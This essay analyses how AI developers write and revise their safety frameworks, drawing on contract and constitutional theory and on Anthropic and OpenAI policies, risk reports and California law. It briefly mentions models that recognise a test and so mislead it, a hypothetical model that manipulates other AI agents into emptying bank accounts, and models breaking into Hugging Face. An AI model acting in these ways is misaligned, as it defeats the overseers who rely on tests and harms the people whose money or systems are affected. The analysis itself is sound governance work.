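| To screen every request with a named filter | Whether the filter is running | Attackers learn to get past it |
| That outside testers will get past its safeguards no more than twice in 1,000 hours | The test result | The test stops resembling real attacks |
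| To keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in 1,000 a year | The argument and calculations | A wrong assumption goes unnoticed |

The promise about catastrophes comes closest to what people care about and should need the fewest amendments, but it is the hardest to enforce. The promise about outside testers is a useful compromise as long as the testers keep changing their methods.

A named security level can combine requirements for results and safeguards. RAND's SL5 describes a result, stopping the most capable state hackers, but a company would need particular controls to reach it. Coglianese and colleagues distinguish performance rules based on an appropriate level of risk from those based on what known technology can achieve. SL5 was based on the threat, so it could require more than any company can yet achieve. A promise to do whatever is reasonably practicable never requires the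 impossible, but it may permit a model whose remaining risk is far too high. A developer therefore also needs a limit on the risk it will accept when nothing more is practicable.

### A minimum safeguard beneath the goal

Most regulators mix the two kinds of rule. American passenger trains, for example, must have cars whose structure absorbs part of the impact in a crash, and must pass crash tests showing that it absorbs enough. Britain also kept prescriptive rules offshore. After Piper Alpha, it required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines, and in 1995 it added regulations on fire and explosion to support the safety cases. Some managers complained about a drift back towards prescription, but a valve protects workers even if the calculations in the safety case are wrong.

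For example, suppose an AI model without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm a year. A particular filter prevents 80% of the harm when it is new and 30% once attackers have learned to get around it. The company might promise to use that filter, to keep measured harm at or below 100 units a year, or both. If the model recognises that it is being tested, the test measures only a tenth of the true harm. The table gives the actual harm if the company does no more than it promised.

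| Promise | Accurate test, new filter | Accurate test, outdated filter | Misleading test, new filter | Misleading test, outdated filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the filter | 200 | 700 | 200 | 700 |
| Keep measured harm to 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 200 | 700 |

The goal protects the public when the filter goes out of date, and the filter limits the damage when the test is misleading. Making both promises is never worse for the public than making one, but it still allows 700 units of harm if both the filter and the test fail. Making both promises also costs more, because the company may have to keep paying for a useless filter.

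An equivalency clause could ease this problem. According to Coglianese and colleagues, such clauses let a firm drop a prescribed technology if it can show that another method performs comparably well. But a misleading test could let a developer replace a good filter with a useless one, much as New Zealand's certifiers approved walls they could not judge. The developer could guard against this by running both safeguards together, and removing the old one only after outside testers had searched for attacks that only the old one would have stopped and found none.

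A commitment's goal should be hard to loosen, since new technology gives the company little reason to change how much harm it will accept. Its list of minimum safeguards should be easy to add to, and the company should be able to replace a safeguard once outsiders have tested the substitute. The company can rely more on the goal when testers can measure the result well, as they can for some kinds of hacking. When the result is harder to measure, as with biological weapons or a model that may behave differently when it recognises a test, the required safeguards should be much stricter, and a good test score should not be enough to remove them.

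## What can a commitment say about situations nobody foresaw?

Commitments that name safeguards or results work only for dangers that somebody foresaw. Sooner or later a model will turn out to be dangerous in a new way, or a rival will do something that nobody expected when writing the framework. Economists study the same problem in contracts. They call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what each party must do in every situation.

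### Why contracts have gaps

The parties to a contract may fail to imagine an event, or find it too expensive to describe. They may also both know what happened but be unable to prove it to a court. Anthropic has run into all three problems, mostly with its threshold for automated AI research, which is meant to mark when AI starts to dramatically speed up its own development.

In February 2026 Anthropic set this threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic said it meant the pace of improvement. By July somebody had raised another case, in which progress is steady or slowing but still far faster than it would be without AI. Anthropic decided that this case would not meet the threshold, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult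 to operationalize".

In a 2024 policy change, Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve specific tests in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often.

In November, it became clear how hard it can be to prove whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that Anthropic had not crossed it. Outsiders could not settle the question because the public version of the report left out evidence they needed.

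### Too rigid or too vague

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi's *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002) shows that contracts can be incomplete in two ways when they are expensive to write. A contract is rigid if it requires the same action in circumstances that call for different ones, and it leaves discretion if it doesn't specify the action precisely enough.

Suppose a developer is considering a promise of 30 days of outside testing before every release. Describing the tests takes 5 units of staff time, and describing an exception for urgent security fixes takes another 3. Testing an urgent fix needlessly causes a loss equivalent to 40 units. If 5% of releases are urgent fixes, leaving out the exception causes an average loss of 2 units, which is less than the 3 needed to write it. The developer should make the promise without the exception, for a total of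 7 units. If 20% of releases are urgent fixes, the average loss rises to 8 units, so the developer should include the exception, which also brings the total to 8. Making no promise is best only if the developer's own choices about testing would do less than 7 units of harm in the first case, or 8 in the second.

Rapid change makes unusual cases more common, which is a reason to write more exceptions or leave more to the developer's discretion. Discretion is the worse choice when the developer's interests differ from the public's. But nobody can write an exception for a case they have not imagined, so a framework also has to specify who will decide when such a case arises.

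### Who decides when the text runs out?

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart use the term "residual right of control" for the power to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and argue that owning something means holding this right over it. One of their examples is an insurance agent's list of clients. If the insurance company owns the list, it can stop the agent from taking the clients elsewhere, so the agent has less reason to work at keeping them. If the agent owns it, the company has less reason to spend money on attracting clients. The right should therefore go to whichever party's effort matters more.

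The same reasoning applies to tests for dangers that no framework lists. Suppose an outside group would have to spend resources worth 3 units to develop such tests, and acting on the results would prevent harm worth 10 units. If the developer may ignore the results and the group expects it to act on one in five, the expected benefit is only 2 units, so the group won't do the work. If the group could hold back a release, the work would be worth doing. But the developer might then invest less in its models, because somebody else could stop their release.

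Grossman and Hart assume that the parties bargain after an unexpected event and reach an efficient agreement. Under that assumption, giving control to the wrong party distorts only what the parties did before the event. But most people an AI model could harm cannot take part in that bargaining, so giving control to the wrong party can also lead to the wrong decision about the model.

When an ordinary contract has a gap, a court can fill it with terms that any reasonable person would have understood. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, stresses how much contracts rely on this. An employee who is told to carry boxes quickly understands that this doesn't mean knocking over a vase on the way. Usually no court can fill the gaps in a voluntary safety framework, so the developer fills them itself. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible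 Scaling Officer or the chief executive resolved any unintended ambiguity, and the officer still makes judgment calls about interpretation. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

Anthropic recently created a gap of this kind. According to Zinner, it disclosed in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model did not seem to meet the threshold. Some of its strongest commitments apply only to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. But a company can meet the threshold through its pace of progress, which isn't a property of any one model. The policy doesn't make clear whether an expected doubling of that pace makes any particular model highly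 capable, so the officer's judgment matters a lot.

### Can a commitment cover harms nobody can name?

In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the idea that unforeseen events must make contracts inefficient. People who cannot describe an event in advance may still be able to foresee how much they could gain or lose. They can then write a contract in terms of those gains and losses, and fill in the physical details once they know them.

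The contract needs a way to make people tell the truth about facts that a court can't check. Suppose a buyer and a seller will both know next year whether a component is worth 10 or 14 to the buyer. The buyer states a value and pays that price, but the seller can challenge a claim of 10. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 5 and may then buy the component for 12. A buyer who values it at 14 will accept, which exposes the lie, and loses 3 overall. If the component is really worth 10, the buyer refuses and the seller pays a heavy fine for a false challenge. The buyer therefore does best by stating the true value, and the seller by challenging only false claims.

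OpenAI's framework already describes dangers partly by their consequences. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or badly hurt thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets full thresholds and safeguards for a kind of capability if the capability could plausibly cause severe harm, the danger is new, the damage would be immediate or impossible to repair, and OpenAI can measure the capability. These criteria could cover a harm that nobody has named. But a new danger will often fail the last criterion, because nobody has built a test for it yet. OpenAI may then study it as a "research category", which usually has much weaker requirements.

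Oliver Hart and John Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They pointed out that the parties may renegotiate when following the contract would be wasteful. If both expect this, the contract's penalties stop being effective. In a sufficiently complex setting, a contract may work no better than no contract. This objection is even stronger for a safety framework, because a developer can amend its own promise without persuading a second party.

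In laboratory tests of mechanisms that use challenges and fines, Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening (2021) found that people retaliated against those who made legitimate challenges. Employees who question their company's account of a model may also fear retaliation. Maskin and Tirole's approach also relies on both sides knowing the facts, whereas an AI developer usually knows far more than the people it might harm. The approach is still useful for deciding which dangers deserve attention, but it doesn't remove the need to choose who decides what to do in unforeseen situations.

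### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

Developers foresaw that a competitor might release a dangerous model without protecting it. They could not know who would do it or how dangerous the model would be, so they wrote clauses that let them lower their own safeguards if this happened.

Anthropic's first clause, in 2023, was narrow. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its commitments in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only if AI would help to stop it. The company would have to consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly. In a footnote, Anthropic also said it would not use the danger of other companies' models to excuse its own models, since that could start a race to the bottom.

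The second version of the policy replaced this with a much broader clause, as GovAI notes. Anthropic might now lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic no longer promised to consult governments first, only to acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

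OpenAI's 2025 clause is stricter about evidence, because it requires confirmation that the other developer has already acted. OpenAI must also share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's. But rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore make weaker safeguards seem sufficient in an ordinary review, where the clause's conditions don't apply.

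In 2026 Anthropic moved the comparison with rivals into its regular risk reports. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Extreme emergency | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic relies heavily on comparison with rivals |
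| Evidence required | A compelling case | No stated standard | Rigorous confirmation | An analysis of rivals' models and safeguards |
| Who decides | The board, after consulting the Trust and governments | The board, after consulting the Trust | The chief executive or a designee, though the board can reverse it | The board and the Trust |
| What the company must disclose | Its case, where possible | The overall risk, including from its own models | The change, and proof that it is still more protective than the rival | The comparison, how it affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get regulation |
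| Limit on loosening | None stated | None stated | Stronger safeguards than the rival's, and no meaningful rise in overall risk | None stated |

Requiring the Trust's approval is an improvement, since the Trust cannot block an ordinary change to the policy. However, Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the approval might come after a release. Its executives can also avoid the requirement by concluding that the comparison did not play a major role.

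All the clauses that rely on a company adding little risk share a weakness, which is that small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a careless developer creates 10 units of risk, and four others each add 2 by lowering their safeguards. The first raises the total by 20%, the second by 17%, the third by 14% and the fourth by 12.5%. Each company can call its own contribution small, especially the later ones, whose percentages are lower, but together they raise the risk by 80%. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but doesn't prevent the increases from adding up.

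The 2026 policy also changed what Anthropic does when it doesn't know enough about its rivals. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others were careless. For its most capable models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments for safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that rivals are careful half the time and Anthropic can find out whether they are in 40% of cases. If it lowered safeguards only after confirming that rivals were careless, the strong safeguards would stay in 80% of cases. If it adopted them only after confirming that rivals were careful, they would apply in 20%. The difference comes entirely from what Anthropic does in the 60% of cases where it can't find out. The promise to delay when clearly ahead would add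 some cases to the 20%.

### Why a loose promise can still feel broken

In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008), Hart and Moore argue that a contract shapes what people feel entitled to, as well as what a court will enforce. Suppose a contract allows any price between 10 and 20. The buyer may feel entitled to 10 and the seller to 20, so both feel cheated at 15. They then do only what the contract requires and withhold cooperation that no court could order. A fixed price of 15 avoids this resentment, but prevents a sale if the seller's costs rise to 17. Flexibility can therefore reduce cooperation even when both sides comply with the contract.

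This helps to explain the anger when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Near the beginning of the 2025 policy, Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The clause about rivals, which gave the company flexibility, was in a footnote on page 13. A reader could feel entitled to the promise and the company to the flexibility without either misreading the document. GovAI adds that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

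Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) says the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes the second version fairly, but it is a poor description of the first version, from 2023, which allowed loosening only in an extreme emergency and rejected comparison with other companies' models. People who relied on the first version had a stronger grievance than those who read the later footnote.

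Hart and Moore's theory is about people who negotiate a contract with each other. Most of the people who relied on Anthropic's promise did not negotiate it, but they can still withdraw cooperation; employees, for example, can leave. A developer could make such withdrawal less likely by putting each exception beside the promise it qualifies, in equally plain language.

GovAI also sees a disadvantage in using an exception instead of openly changing the policy. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and invoked the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

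### A harm that nobody listed

Suppose that a week before a release, testers find that a model can persuade other companies' AI agents to empty the bank accounts they manage. The model doesn't break into any system, so it doesn't reach a cyber threshold, and no other threshold covers the ability. With millions of such agents in use, the losses could be enormous, but nobody has a reliable test for the ability.

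A framework can leave unforeseen situations unaddressed. The company is then free to release the model or hold it back. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if its policy doesn't require it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company held back general release of new advanced models in November. But if a company goes ahead with a release, a framework that doesn't address the situation gives nobody else grounds to object. Anthropic's current policy would not require it to publish a separate analysis before its next regular report, because the rules on early updates cover only biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research.

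A general duty of care would require the company to take reasonable precautions against any severe harm, listed or not. Anthropic had something close to this until February 2026, because its commitment to keep catastrophic risks at acceptable levels also covered dangers it had not listed. Employees and critics could cite such a duty when objecting to the release. But the duty may change little if the chief executive decides what is reasonable. In this example, executives could honestly disagree about whether an unmeasured danger justifies missing a launch date.

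The third design is an automatic temporary hold, which stops the release until a named body decides. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a version of this for the dangers it listed. If a test showed that a model might need stronger protections than the company had ready, Anthropic would pause training before investigating whether the test was too cautious. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would lock down its weights and immediately convene a group, including the chief executive and the head of information security, to consider deleting them.

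A hold for unlisted dangers needs a trigger other than a test score. It could start when, for example, two designated people state in writing that they see a plausible route to severe harm that no threshold covers. The framework would define severe harm by its consequences, as OpenAI's does, so nobody would need to have predicted the route.

To compare the three designs, suppose that releasing the model would do 1,000 units of harm if the danger is real, and that holding it for two weeks to investigate would do 28. The body in charge recognises a real danger 95% of the time, and the company can then fix it with no further harm. Under silence, we assume the company counts only a tenth of the harm from release, so it releases the model unless the chance of real danger is above about 30%. Under the duty of care, we assume it decides half the time that the duty requires the same investigation.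 The table shows the average loss to everyone.

| Design | 10% chance that the danger is real | 3% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| General duty of care | 66.5 | 29.8 | 19.3 |
| Automatic hold | 33 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The hold is by far the best design when the concern is serious and the worst when it is far-fetched. It breaks even at a chance of about 3%, so anyone who can start a hold should have to give specific reasons. Limiting what a hold stops would also help. If the company stopped only the wider release, while still serving existing customers and continuing its safety research, the loss from a hold might fall from 28 to 7. A hold would then be worthwhile at any chance above about 0.7%.

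The choice of body matters even more. If the body failed to stop 80% of real dangers, the average loss at a 10% chance of danger would be 108. That is worse than silence, because the company would bear the loss from the delay and usually release the dangerous model anyway. Executives who count only a tenth of the harm would therefore be a poor choice. Anthropic's Trust is more promising because it already has to approve risk reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals, but it would need staff who could understand the evidence within two weeks.

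Whatever the body decides, the company should write the new danger into its framework before lifting the hold. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model came close to the next level of risk, training could not resume until the company had defined that level, updated the policy and put the new security measures in place. In the bank-account example, the company would add a description of the ability and the precautions against it to the framework, and testers could check the next model for that ability.

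## Should decision procedures be fixed more firmly than thresholds?

A temporary hold can deal with a danger that nobody listed because it specifies only who must examine the model, how quickly, and what the company may do in the meantime. It is a procedural commitment, one that governs how a developer makes, reviews or discloses its decisions. There is a good argument for making such commitments harder to change than thresholds. A threshold depends on what its authors knew about one danger, and a new training method can make it useless within months. The reasons for letting an outsider read the evidence, or for recording why a board changed its mind, are much the same whatever the danger. Under the earlier formula for review intervals, a commitment that becomes outdated a quarter as fast can go twice as long between reviews.

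### Rules about changing rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a society with only primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do. Its members had no way to deliberately change the rules or to settle doubts about what they were. Hart thought a legal system also needs secondary rules, which establish how to recognise a valid rule, who may change it and who decides whether somebody has broken it. A capability threshold works like a primary rule, and the clause about who may amend it is a secondary rule. A threshold can change often and still bind a developer, as long as everybody knows which version is in force and whose approval a new one needs.

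John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) explains why the secondary rules need more protection. Ely argued that American judges should leave most policy choices to elected legislatures but guard the process for making them, because politicians in power cannot be trusted to protect the means of removing them from office. He thought a constitution was a poor place for policies. Americans added Prohibition to theirs in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. Managers at an AI company have a similar conflict of interest. They may know best where to set a threshold, but they should not decide whether its critics can publish.

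The political theorist Stephen Holmes adds that fixed procedures can make decisions easier. In *Passions and Constraint* (1995), he compares constitutional rules to the rules of a game or a grammar, which make it possible to play or speak. A board that had to agree on who may read the evidence each time a model was ready would have to settle that question when it had the least time to do so.

In the best-known comparison for self-binding, Jon Elster likened it to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. But in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) Elster largely withdrew the comparison for constitutions, because the people who write them are often trying to bind somebody else. Ulysses's plan also works only if the sailors refuse to untie him when he orders it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust partly fills the sailors' role. Since April 2026 it has been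 able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. But the board only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy, so it could remove both powers without the Trust's consent.

### What gets fixed along with a procedure

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron objects to entrenchment itself. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would drive him mad, but Waldron argues that citizens who later disagree with a constitutional rule have usually just thought about it again. Entrenchment then lets the earlier side win without having the better argument. Waldron also points out that people disagree about procedures as well as policies, so a procedure is not a neutral way to settle other disagreements.

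The democratic part of this objection has little force against a company, whose directors have no claim to an equal say over risks to the public. But Waldron's doubt about procedures is a problem for the argument that procedures stay up to date. Anthropic's changelog lists 14 changes in the four amendments between April and July 2026, of which nine concern procedure and only three concern a threshold. Some procedural changes, such as the Trust's new powers, added oversight. At least one reduced it, since the company must now show completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

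This count overstates how quickly procedures go out of date, because Anthropic had introduced most of these procedures in February and was still correcting the details. It kept the main duty to publish risk reports throughout, but it rewrote its threshold for automated AI research twice and was still unsure in November how to apply it. It is probably best to fix the main duty firmly and leave the details adjustable. Anthropic's first framework fixed one such detail, a three-month testing interval, which the company missed by three days and later lengthened.

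Another objection, from Laurence Tribe's *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980), a reply to Ely, is that choosing a fair process requires substantive views about whose interests matter. For example, a framework could allow a release unless an outside reviewer objects within 30 days, or forbid it until the reviewer agrees. Both rules are procedural, but if reviewers reach no conclusion about half of all models, the first rule allows the release of all of those models and the second allows none. The choice between these rules is the company's most important decision about risk, and calling it a procedural detail would hide that.

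Tribe's objection has less force against duties to keep records, publish reasons and show outsiders the evidence. These duties are not neutral either, since they favour people who have good reasons, but most critics could accept that bias. But rules about what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe need the same justification as a threshold.

### Do procedures change what people do?

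For over fifty years, the National Environmental Policy Act, a demanding procedural law, has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), opponents of a proposed ski resort in Washington State argued that the Forest Service should have had a complete plan for reducing the damage. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Once the agency had studied the effects properly, it could have approved the resort even if that meant losing the whole local herd of mule deer.

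Nobody ever built the resort. Opponents can use a procedural law to delay a project until its backers give up, even when the law cannot forbid the project. But the length of the delay depends on how long the paperwork and lawsuits take, and only loosely on how harmful the project is. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that full impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit, which agencies can extend. An AI developer that fixed a review procedure without a deadline could accidentally commit itself to a long pause or, more likely, give itself a reason to abandon the procedure.

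Better evidence of an effect on conduct comes from laws, passed by fourteen states for toxic chemicals, that require factories to plan how to pollute less but don't require them to carry out the plan. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in pollution at plants under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. The planning requirement reduced plants' releases of toxic chemicals by roughly 30%, but the effect faded after about six years.

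The true effect may be smaller, because plants reported their own releases and only had to report a chemical if they used more than a set amount. Bennear later found that in Massachusetts, as much as 40% of the apparent decline could have come from plants dropping below that amount. The early effect is still plausible, because a plant that studies its own waste often finds that it is throwing away chemicals it paid for. An AI developer that studies its risks may also find low-cost improvements. A planning duty is much less likely to work when the study shows that the company should give up a profitable model release.

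Disclosure can also work when the audience is able to react. From 1998, American water suppliers had to report their water quality to customers every year, and larger ones had to mail the report to each household. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that those required to mail reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Unlike readers of an AI risk report, water customers know that a report of contamination concerns them and have an agreed definition of a violation.

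### What Anthropic's risk reports have exposed

Risk reports are the main procedural replacement for Anthropic's old promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky is enthusiastic about the reports and the move towards outside review. Each report must cover what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, make the decisions that follow from it, and then inform the board and the Trust.

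In the first outside review, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". The review led Anthropic to plan a revision of the public report, but customers were already using the model.

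In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been missing from contractors' conversations for eleven months, and it revised its February verdict for the worse, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had introduced its first such filters in May 2025, so the eleven-month gap was probably still open when it published the February report. A duty to report did not prevent the lapse or reveal it quickly, but without one, outsiders might never have heard of it.

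In the policy, Anthropic also promises either to keep its practices in line with what a risk report describes or to report noteworthy deviations, usually in a later report. It should try hard to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, but it can keep this particular promise by disclosing a temporary lapse. The policy also provides for a third party to check Anthropic's main procedures about once a year, but not "substantive outcomes". This is close to the Supreme Court's reading of the environmental law.

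How much a review can reveal depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, which was written for METR, or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. In its separate study of automated research, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most useful, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on that material. That right is worth fixing firmly, because it lets reviewers tell readers how much they are missing without revealing the company's secrets.

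Anthropic's policy has stronger terms for the reviews it requires. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report, have no financial interest in the company, and may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. But the policy requires a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which GovAI calls a very high bar. That bar is the threshold for automated research, so any uncertainty about the threshold also makes it uncertain when a review is required, even though the procedure was supposed to outlast the threshold.

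Reviews can also arrive too late. METR published its review of the research section on November 5 and agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. The review came 16 weeks after the date it covered and four days before Anthropic published a system card for a newer model.

Anthropic's most revealing disclosure that autumn came through a different procedure, a filing for investors. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its research until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over important omissions from such a filing, whereas nobody has a comparable right to sue over omissions from a voluntary risk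 report. That legal risk probably made Anthropic more careful about what it included in the filing.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes some of these procedures mandatory. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), the fines for breaking a framework also apply to missing documents and misleading statements.

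The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so it could loosen a commitment, release a model the next day and publish its explanation weeks later. OpenAI's response to Astra, from the first warning to the release, took 27 days. Anthropic's own policy is stricter because the company has to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. California also dropped a stronger procedure before passing the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version that would have required independent audits from 2030.

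A procedural law can miss new dangers just as a threshold can. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had no duty to disclose it under the Californian law, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that OpenAI asked the state in August to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This request, from the company whose accident had revealed the gap, is a reason to let legislators or a regulator update the triggers for a duty more easily than the duty itself.

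The EU's Code of Practice requires slightly more of developers that sign it. Zhu explains that they must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, include with each update a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the European AI Office within five business days. The AI Office therefore receives the documents it would need to check whether each changelog is complete.

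Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The order of such steps would matter. If companies had to hire outside auditors a month before anyone set minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, they would be choosing auditors without knowing what the auditors should check. The rules would then need to let companies replace an auditor who turned out to lack the right skills, but not one who reached an unwelcome conclusion.

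Amodei proposes five principles for federal legislation. Three are procedures that mainly produce information: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit how fast companies can advance. Amodei would let the government block risky training, and suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The length of that wait is itself a threshold and could go out of date as fast as any other.

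Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees, although he considers Anthropic's own safety practices far from adequate. Liability matters most when laws are procedural, because a company can follow every step and still make a reckless decision. If following the steps were a defence in court, companies would have a reason to focus on documenting compliance instead of improving their safeguards.

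### Listing every changed commitment

A justification explains why a developer changed its framework, but readers also need to know what changed. Zhu found that developers' accounts fully identified only about a third of material changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

One entry for OpenAI's 2025 revision might have recorded that the old framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", while the new one has only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, which makes the commitment looser. OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its own list. Similarly, Anthropic did not mention in its account of version 3.0 that it had removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

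The existing duty to give reasons does not seem to have made revisions clearer. Developers failed to fully identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Across all eight, developers that listed more separate items left fewer changes unidentified, while the length of the account mattered less.

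A complete list of changes would take little work to compile. Version 3.0 contained 86 material changes, more than any other revision Zhu traced. At an hour each, one person could list them in about two weeks, and the people who drafted the changes would already know most of them.

Suppose a company would lose trust worth $30 million if the public noticed that it had weakened a commitment. Developers now fully identify about 30% of weakenings, so if the public notices only those, the expected loss is $9 million. If a list raised the chance of notice to 90%, the expected loss would be $27 million. The list would deter a weakening worth $20 million to the company, but not one worth $50 million. It would work best against small, convenient changes that add up over several revisions, and would do little to protect a promise that had become very expensive to keep.

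A developer could still describe a loosening as neutral or hide it among hundreds of trivial edits. Publishing a marked-up copy, as Anthropic usually does, prevents omissions but does not show which edits matter. In the marked-up revision that Zhu checked, readers had to work out the direction of two of the five material changes themselves. A good list would therefore be published with the marked-up copy, and a regulator or auditor could check a sample of its entries.

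Readers also need the old text. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed a file but kept the same address or version label, and in two of them the changes were material. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its legal compliance framework but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody can check the changelog against them. By contrast, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has finished or substantially changed. Readers can see, for example, that Anthropic recorded its goal of outperforming its bug bounty programme as complete almost three months early. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

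### Who can waive a procedure, and what can it stop?

If the chief executive can skip a procedure, it may bind the company less than a vague threshold that the board controls. Even a mandatory procedure may only require the company to disclose a decision it has already carried out.

| Procedure | Who can waive or avoid it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular risk report | The board, by amending the policy | Expose a decision, sometimes after release |
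| Approval by the board and Trust when Anthropic relies on comparison with rivals | Executives, by judging that the comparison played no major role | Stop a decision |
| Compulsory outside review at Anthropic | The company, by concluding that no model is highly capable | Expose a decision |
| Outside review requested by the Trust | The Trust, by not asking, or the board, by amending the policy | Expose a decision, if the review is public |
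| California's justification for a changed framework | The legislature, though the developer first judges whether a change is material | Expose a change up to 30 days later |
| Changelog under the EU's Code | The developer, by leaving the Code and showing compliance in another way | Expose a change, at least to the AI Office |
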